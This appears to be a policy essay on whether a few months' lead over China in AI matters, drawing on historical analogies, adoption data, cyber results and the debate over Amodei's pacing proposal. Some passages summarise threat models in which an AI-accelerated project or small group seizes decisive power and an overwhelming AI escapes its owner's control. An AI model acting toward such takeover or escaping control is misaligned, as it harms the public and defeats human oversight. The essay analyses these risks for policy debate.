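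Cooperation didn't prevent competition with the United States. In 1952 physicists at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, found a way to keep a beam of particles narrow, which made much more powerful accelerators affordable. They explained the idea to visitors from CERN before publishing it. CERN changed its plans and had its accelerator running in November 1959, about eight months before Brookhaven's. But Brookhaven's physicists used theirs better, making two discoveries in the next few years that won Nobel prizes.

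CERN is a poor model for a technology that governments think could win wars. Particle physicists had little reason to hide their results, and no member country expected the next discovery to threaten another member. Cost was also less of an obstacle. CERN's Large Hadron Collider took about ten years to build, at an average of $475 million a year (Maas, 2020), which is less than even one large AI company can afford.

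### Weather forecasting, an early contest for computing power

Weather forecasting in the 1950s resembles AI more closely in one respect, because a country needed both a published method and a scarce computer. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how countries learned to forecast the weather by solving the equations of physics on a computer. In 1950 the American meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues, including von Neumann, made the first such forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer that took about 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast.

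They published their method in a Swedish journal. Its founder, the Swedish-American meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby, had returned to Stockholm after the war and invited many former colleagues to visit. In Japan a group at Tokyo University published its own research on the method in the same year, and one of its members spent 1952 to 1954 with Charney at Princeton. The ideas therefore spread within months. Using them every day took much longer:

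| Country | First computer dedicated to forecasting | Regular computer forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| Britain | 1959 | 1965 |

Four of the five countries began regular forecasts in the year they got the computer. Japan had the knowledge nine years before it had a suitable machine. Britain took six years to begin after getting a machine, partly because the machine was about 40 times slower than Japan's and British scientists had chosen a method that needed more calculation. Their research director was also unenthusiastic about machines replacing forecasters. In 1965 a new head of the weather service announced a press conference for the following month to present the new forecasts, and his staff had them ready in time.

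Sweden's early success also involved export controls. In 1948 the American government signalled that it would tightly restrict computer exports. The Swedes built their own computer, drawing heavily on von Neumann's design, and it was briefly the fastest in the world in 1953. When the United States relaxed its controls in the 1960s, competition from IBM helped destroy the Swedish computer industry. This fits the argument that export controls can protect a foreign industry. But Sweden could build a leading computer from a known design in a few years, and China cannot yet do the same with the most advanced chips and the machines that make them.

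The early leaders in weather forecasting did not stay ahead. Yang writes that American weather models now lag behind European and British ones, partly because the American weather service has less computing power than its European counterpart. Countries that came second lost little, because a good forecast in Stockholm did not make a forecast in Tokyo less useful.

### How AI compares

| | Atomic bomb | Apollo | CERN | Weather forecasting | AI |
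|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | One government | One government | Many governments | Mostly governments | Mostly private companies |
| Secrecy | Extreme, but spies got in | Limited in the United States | Results published | Methods published | Methods often secret, models on sale or free to download |
| Scarce inputs | Uranium, plutonium | Large rockets, engineers | Accelerators | Computers | Advanced chips, memory, electricity |
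| Ease of copying | Hard, even with the design | Hard | Results free to all | Easy with a computer | Easy for a published model, harder for a secret one |
| Commercial use | None for the weapon | Little | Little at first | Many indirect uses | Large and immediate |
| Finish line | A test explosion | A landing and safe return | None | None | None that everyone accepts |

AI already costs as much as the Manhattan Project and Apollo did, relative to the size of the economy. Each programme cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year, while NASA's total spending peaked at about 0.7%. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. If they spend it all, that is $125 billion a year, also about 0.4% of GDP. Other companies are building data centres too, so the total for AI is higher. By contrast, CERN's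 collider cost well under 0.01% of its member countries' combined GDP each year.

Taxpayers funded the atomic bomb programme because nobody could sell bombs to pay for building more. AI companies have customers and investors, so a country can end up with several competing projects that its government never planned. But unlike the Manhattan Project, which had no customers, these companies have to let customers use their models to earn money, and rivals can use the same access to distil the models by training their own on the outputs.

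An AI model is also faster to copy than a bomb. Stolen plans saved the Soviet Union time, but it still needed mines, reactors and factories to build its first bomb, and more time to build an arsenal. A stolen AI model is ready to run on chips the thief already owns. For the same reason, an AI leader could put a new model to use much faster than the Americans could build bombs in 1946. A lead in AI may therefore let a country do more than the atomic monopoly did, even though the lead would probably be shorter.

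*Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* argues that AI, like the bomb, will become easier to build with time, and that the first country to build it will bear significant costs but may also gain significant advantages. The Soviet case only partly supports this. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, while the Soviet programme had 600,000 in 1951. Even without the roughly 300,000 who were finding and mining uranium, the Soviet programme was more than twice as large. Followers may save on failed experiments but still spend more overall, especially if they are in a hurry and lack the leader's industry.

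### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every intellectual task. It proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

The comparison with the atomic bomb holds best if the first AGI would have overwhelming military value. Aschenbrenner expects this, and wrote in Situational Awareness that superintelligence might give an advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. A government could then have good reason to concentrate researchers, chips and electricity in a few secure places, as Groves did with physicists and uranium. It could also keep the best model off the market, which would stop rivals from training their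 own models on its outputs.

Money is a weaker argument for a government AI project, since companies already spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Secrecy would also make it harder to recruit researchers. The Manhattan Project relied on foreign-born physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, though one of its spies, Klaus Fuchs, came with the British team. American AI research depends heavily on people who grew up in China, so a secret project would lose many of its best researchers if it excluded them and would have to accept some risk of leaks if it didn't. Screening by origin alone would also miss spies like Oscar Seborer, an American.

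Announcing a project would probably provoke a response too, as Truman's announcement of the hydrogen bomb did. The Manhattan Project was secret until Hiroshima, but the commission made its proposal in public.

Governments can also be wrong about the race they are in. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt. The Americans kept going after Germany's defeat. With AGI, it would be hard even to know when to stop, because no test would show that someone had built it as clearly as an explosion shows that a bomb works.

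On 24 November 2025, a year after the commission's proposal, President Trump created the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research. His executive order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025), though the programme is less like that project than the commission's proposal was. The Department of Energy, which runs the programme, also invoked Apollo.

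The Genesis Mission centres on a shared AI platform that will use the government's scientific data, and it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (McKenzie, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* lists six priority fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The platform will also combine computing resources, including the supercomputers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Some of these laboratories began as parts of the Manhattan Project.

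The Genesis Mission has no single product, and there is no agreed way to measure whether science has become twice as productive. Weather forecasting is a better comparison. The American government helped create that field by giving scientists access to computers, buying machines early and making military and civilian agencies work together. If the Genesis Mission succeeds in the same way, much of the benefit will probably spread abroad through published discoveries.

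## What a lead of a few months is worth

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it could not impose its terms on the Soviet Union. Its lead over China in AI is much shorter, probably four to eight months on broad tests. Those months could be worth a lot if a country can use a new model within days, but very little if it needs ten years to get the model into hospitals and factories.

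### Inventing a technology and using it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have risen by using *general-purpose technologies* widely, and that who invented them mattered much less. These are technologies that almost every industry can use, such as steam engines, electricity and computers. Ding argues against an older theory that a country rises by dominating a few new industries and taking most of the profits before others catch up. People who expect the owner of the best AI model to win usually assume something like the older theory.

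The two theories differ on the decades before the First World War. German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and German universities led in chemistry, so under the older theory Germany should have replaced Britain as the leading industrial economy. The United States did so instead. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make parts interchangeable. American companies used them to make rifles, then sewing machines, bicycles and farm machinery. As evidence, Ding compares how countries trained engineers and agreed on industrial standards. American technical schools trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who could carry methods from one industry to another.

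But the United States also had a much larger home market than Britain or Germany, and plenty of coal, iron and land. Machine tools may have spread partly because the economy was already growing fast. Ding's book has only two other main cases, Britain's industrial revolution and Japan's failure to overtake the United States in the late twentieth century, and three cases are too few to rule out such explanations. All three also concern economic growth over decades, so they are a poor guide to a cyberattack that takes an afternoon. Ding and Allan Dafoe argued in *Engines of Power* that armed forces also take a long time to absorb a general-purpose technology.

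Factories show why this takes so long. The first power stations opened in 1882, but it took almost forty years for electric motors to supply half the power in American factories. Owners gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt the factory so that each machine had its own motor.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. They estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

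AI will almost certainly spread faster than the railway did, because anyone with a phone can try it. Even so, a country that is six months late in building a model could easily make up the time by being quicker to use it. The lead in actual use is:

lead in use = lag + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

Suppose Chinese companies match an American model six months after its release. If American hospitals need three years to adopt the American model and Chinese hospitals need two to adopt theirs, Chinese patients benefit six months before American ones.

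### Who uses AI

Surveys of AI use measure different things, and most of the figures below are more than a year old. Microsoft uses data from its own products to estimate the share of people who use AI, adjusting for how common those products are. The Anthropic Economic Index covers only Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys companies, and the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) surveys individuals.

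| Who counted | What they measured | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | United Arab Emirates 64%, Singapore 61%, United States 28% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Use of Claude relative to working-age population (1 = proportionate) | Singapore 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Companies with at least ten employees that use AI | Denmark 42%, whole EU 20%, Romania 5% |
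| CNNIC, June 2025 | People who use generative AI | China 37% |

The two organisations counted in different ways, so the American and Chinese percentages don't show that China is ahead. Comparisons within one row are safer. By Microsoft's measure, the United Arab Emirates uses AI more than twice as much as the United States, although the United States has most of the models near the frontier and the Emirates has none. Danish companies are eight times as likely to use AI as Romanian ones, and differences in access to the best model can't explain the gap, because companies in both countries can buy the same models.

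None of these surveys measures whether businesses have reorganised around chatbots, which is also different from having tried one. Revenue is a rough guide to how much customers value AI. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. American companies therefore take most of the revenue from selling AI, at least for now. This is partly because Chinese companies give their best models away, and people who use a free model benefit from it without adding to anyone's revenue.

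Much of that benefit goes to third countries. Jane Munga reports in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Google's models come second, with 83,000 derivatives. Many of these derivatives probably have hardly any users, but developers clearly choose models for reasons other than who leads at the frontier.

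Munga's main example is Sunflower, a language model for Ugandan languages. Its developer built it on Qwen 3 and then used Google's open Gemma for newer work. Small Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen, but they need less computing power to run and fit on a phone. Developers can also train them for speech as well as text, which matters where many people read little. According to Munga, African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese, and would switch if American companies offered something better.

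In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the countries where companies first build the most capable systems will shape the rules and norms for AI. In the Ugandan case, Sunflower's developer switched from a Chinese to an American model, though no government had won or lost a race. This suggests that a model's users also have some influence, because they can switch models, and that a lead in adoption may be as temporary as a lead in capability.

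### Where a few months might be enough

The argument about slow adoption fails if the leader needs only a small group of people to use the model, as in hacking. A few dozen specialists with enough chips could immediately start using a model that no rival has, without waiting for hospitals or factories to change anything.

Their gains could also outlast the lead. An attacker who finds an unknown flaw can break into a network, hide a way back in and keep using it after rival countries have equally good models. A defender can repair the flaw before a rival's model finds it, and the repair still works when the rival catches up. Jason Furman's remark that the second-best model may simply not work fits this case better than any other.

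Claude Mythos Preview provides a partial test of what a lead of a few months is worth. Anthropic's staff could use the model from late February 2026, but the company did not release it to the public. When British and American government testers examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 in late July, it was still clearly weaker than Mythos at hacking. American developers therefore had hacking abilities at Mythos's level to themselves for at least five months.

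During those months, a moderate difference in ability meant a very large difference in results, because an attacker gains nothing from an incomplete break-in. On the Chrome browser test, K3 earned more than half of Mythos Preview's score when partial progress counted, but it never ran code of its choice on the target machine. The best models did so for about half the flaws.

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, predicted in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities "within the next six months or so", or by about November, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. 80,000 Hours later still expected a Chinese equal of Mythos Preview within months. In October Epoch AI put Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, about the time that had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos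 Preview. That estimate is an average over many tests and can't show whether GLM-5.3 could carry out the same attacks as Mythos Preview, so the end of the exclusive period is uncertain.

The benefit to the United States is harder to judge. Sacks recommended using the time to scan American software for hidden flaws and repair them. The companies that write widely used software can do this quickly, but every hospital and water company then has to install the repair, and many take months or years. Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to install it may be worse off for a while. So even in cybersecurity, part of the benefit depends on how fast ordinary organisations act. American agencies have not reported using the months for attacks.

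The armed forces have a similar problem. Lorna Enow's *The 30-Day problem* describes a January 2026 Pentagon directive to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. If the Pentagon manages that, it keeps about five months of a six-month lead. If approval and training take a year, China's armed forces could be using an equally good model first.

The leader could gain even more from using AI for AI research. This gain hardly depends on adoption by outsiders, because a company that builds a new model can use it to develop the next one the same day, without releasing it. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news reports. Writing code is only part of research, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says AI has been advancing much faster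 since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

In an essay on AI-enabled coups, Forethought argues that if such systems eventually do all the research, the leading project could improve its methods much faster than its rivals and run millions of superintelligent systems at once. Distillation would not threaten its lead as long as the project kept its best model off the market. By the time a rival reached the point where this acceleration began, the leader might be several generations ahead. It could then develop weapons or break into networks without waiting for the rest of the economy.

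Forethought adds that a few executives or officials might demand exclusive access to the best systems. In that case the winner would be a small group of people. Other citizens would gain little from a national lead they had no control over, and their country might be the group's first victim.

The argument is strong for work done entirely on computers, but weaker where the leader needs new factories or has to run long experiments on scarce chips. It also depends on AI speeding up research enormously. A lag of a few months can be decisive if AI does decades of research in that time, as in the models of a growing lead. But if research goes only three times as fast, six months produce at most eighteen months of ordinary progress. The cyber results can't settle this, because they come from a period when people still did most of the research.

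### Slowing down by no more than the lead

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed pacing AI development so that safety work could keep up. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

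Until there is such an agreement, Amodei thinks, the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down. If they slow down by more than their lead, companies connected with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible by continuing the export controls. The argument depends on three claims:

- A Chinese lead would be very dangerous.
- China would go on at the same speed if the United States slowed down.
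- Export controls and defences against distillation can preserve or lengthen the lead.

The first claim is partly about politics, so evidence on diffusion can't settle it. Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. The danger would be smaller if Americans could copy a Chinese lead within months, as the Chinese have copied American leads, and larger if a leading Chinese company stopped publishing its weights, as Alibaba has done with its biggest Qwen 4 model.

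The second claim looks doubtful if China's progress depends heavily on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers can distill American models, use methods that Americans have already proved, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

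This estimate rests mostly on IFP's figure of 13 months for a 16-fold advantage in computing power. According to ChinaTalk, the 16-fold figure compares the computing power that the leading companies in each country can use, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If so, it comes closer to counting chips by user than the published counts do, since those go by owner or location, and the 13-month figure is more credible than those counts would suggest. But IFP is still extrapolating from past trends, and it has little evidence about how much distillation helps.

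The technology-gap model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a follower is a steady seven months behind, with half its speed coming from its own research and half from copying, and the leader then permanently slows by a quarter.

| | If the follower keeps its speed | If the follower has less to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Leader slows by a quarter for good | Follower overtakes after 28 months | Lag shrinks to 4.7 months and stays there |
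| Leader stops completely | Follower draws level after 7 months | Follower draws level after 9.7 months |

Amodei's limit is right for the first column. In the second, the leader stays ahead as long as it moves faster than the follower could through its own research alone, which in this example means at more than half the leader's former speed. But the split into halves is only a guess, and the follower's own research might not stay constant. If American companies slowed down, investors could move money to China, and ambitious researchers could move there too.

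ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make American companies hold back finished models for longer. If they waited six extra months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real lead might hardly change. The public comparison would look worse for the United States, because it leaves out unreleased models. But such a rule would not slow the research inside the companies, which is Amodei's main worry.

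Limits on computing power would shrink the lead more. At 3.25 months for each doubling, American companies would lose about 3 months of their lead if they gave up half their computing power, and the whole lead if they gave up three quarters.

By his own rule, Amodei could not get all the time he wants from American restraint alone. He writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he also says, according to Freedom Bunker, that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. To gain two years, China would also have to slow down, either by agreement or because it has less to copy.

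Amodei writes in his second essay that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It has also stopped using new frontier models for research on future models in the first 14 days after training, except for safety work. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that Claude would take six more generations to get from the start of runaway self-improvement to a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days each time would add 84 days. Waiting 90 days each time would add almost 18 months, more than the American lead and so more than Amodei's own rule allows. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could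 keep working with the previous model.

A single company has even less room to delay than a country. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's delay therefore did little, if anything, to reduce the United States' lead over China, though it may have reduced Anthropic's own lead over its American rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that a leading company pulls others towards better practices but also "accelerates the field".

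Rather than weigh the value of a lead, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, because he believes authoritarian countries must not build it first. If the ban's supporters think nobody can control such a system, how fast AI spreads matters little to their case, because the system would be dangerous in any country's hands.

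### Does every month count?

David Sacks draws the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate of the lead. In June 2026 he warned that too much regulation could make the United States lose its lead, which he put at only six to nine months (Nora Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). "So really, every month counts," he said. In September he told CBS News that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused all development (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He thinks companies can manage the risks and any that can't should step aside.

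Most proposals fall far short of a pause in all development, and they would shorten the lead by different amounts, a difference Sacks's slogan leaves out. A rule that adds a month of testing before every release makes each model a month late, so it shortens the lead by one month in total. A rule that slows the research itself shortens the lead further every year.

There is also little sign that American regulation is why China has stayed close. Gary Marcus makes this point in *An open letter to David Sacks*, a July reply, and suggests that the United States consider working with China. American companies developed their recent models with little federal regulation, and China's lag stayed within the same few months throughout.

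If every month counts, the argument applies to chips too. Yet as the White House's AI adviser, Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, according to 80,000 Hours. TrendForce reported an estimate that large H200 exports could have advanced China's computing capacity by years. Sacks could answer that sales keep other countries dependent on American technology, but he would then be giving up months at the frontier for influence over adoption, which means that not every month counts. The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while making policy. He says ethics officials approved this.

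Evidence from cybersecurity would support Sacks if it showed that American defenders repaired most of the serious flaws before a Chinese model could find them, because a month's delay would then have left some of those flaws open. For most other uses, the adoption figures are evidence against his view. A company that took two years to start using AI will lose little by getting a better model in July instead of June.

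### How much of a lead would be enough?

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that stricter export controls would put the United States far enough ahead to feel comfortable about slowing down. She asked how far that was, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from the policies that the unspoken answer is always "further". If so, no government will ever decide that its lead is big enough to slow down, and the lead can never serve the purpose Amodei has in mind for it.

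Qian thinks the reason is psychological. People in Washington combine evidence about frontier models with worries about talent, electricity, data and the spread of Chinese open models, so good news about one leaves them anxious about the others. She considers most of these worries exaggerated. One is that China's large population and surveillance system give it a data advantage. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and developers in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Chinese companies also still buy specialised data for the later stages of training, which account for a growing share of progress.

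Her argument is convincing about the talk in Washington, but wanting a larger lead isn't always irrational. If AI progress speeds up, each month of lead represents more capability and each month of delay gives up more, so no fixed number of months would stay right. A government could still decide in advance what lead would be enough. For example, it could require that when a new model finds flaws, American hospitals and power companies install the fixes before a Chinese model can find the same flaws. If officials set such a condition and slowed down once it was met, they would prove her wrong.

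### Talk of a race, and what China says

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, has argued that talk of a race helps create one. He and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could encourage companies to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese government effort to reach superintelligence first, and that Americans who described such an effort could provoke one.

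American officials talk this way. In clips that opened a Brookings podcast episode, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was trailing "substantially" and that the United States wanted to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country could not lose "the AI arms race". Talk alone can matter, as when President Truman's announcement about the hydrogen bomb led Stalin to approve a full programme.

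Rhetoric is probably only part of the explanation. Roussel and colleagues mention that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, answered calls for a moratorium by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Companies in both countries also compete for customers, and would do so even if politicians said nothing. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim would gain support if Chinese state spending on frontier training rose after American declarations rather than after new American models. Evidence that Beijing had been concentrating chips in a few secret projects all along would weaken it.

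The Chinese government officially opposes the race. After Amodei published his essay in September, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook for containing China, The Korea Times reports in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). A senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. The head of the Ministry of State Security also called for a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks, according to Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

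Xi Jinping has proposed a framework for governing AI among developing countries and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. At home, the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The focus on adoption is close to Ding's advice, though he found in a 2023 article that China was much better at innovation than at spreading new technology through its economy.

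Sharing is a convenient policy for a country that is behind, because it has more to receive than to give. China already restricts foreign travel by its leading AI researchers, which is hard to reconcile with openly exchanging knowledge. Its commitment to sharing would be more believable if Chinese companies took the lead and kept publishing their best model weights. But China's official position contradicts the simplest American account, in which both governments have the same goal and only one can reach it.

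### Reasons to race and reasons to cooperate

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the greater the advantage superintelligence would give, the more dangerous it is to race for it. Governments want to reach it first because they expect it to give a decisive military advantage. If they are right, a rival about to lose everything has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader's data centres before the leader succeeds. A system powerful enough to overwhelm another great power may also be too powerful for its owner to control, and whoever did control it might no longer need to answer to voters.

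Bauschard finds the same tension in Amodei's essay. He asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants for it, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI that made every other kind of power irrelevant. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so agreements collapse. In a trust dilemma, governments can ease each other's fears by proving that they are holding back. Embedded evaluators might help with that, if each country accepted the other's reports.

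Their argument works best at the extremes. If superintelligence would bring total victory, racing is extremely dangerous, and if everyone would have it a few months later anyway, there is little to race for. But a lead may also be worth something in between, as it seems to have been in hacking during 2026. A government may then be tempted to race without being frightened enough to make an agreement.

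Fast diffusion has mixed effects on Katzke and Futerman's case, as it does in the game-theory models, because it makes the prize smaller but keeps the rivals close. They would have the most reason for hope if followers could copy nearly everything within months and both governments knew it. They would have the least if the two countries were level but each still believed that the first to automate AI research could leave the other behind permanently.

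Governments have so far agreed only on smaller things. In late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Sacks also expected the two countries to find common ground on keeping cyber-capable models away from "rogue actors". Both countries have that interest regardless of who is ahead, because criminals can download an open model from either one, but each such model a company publishes makes the interest harder to act on.
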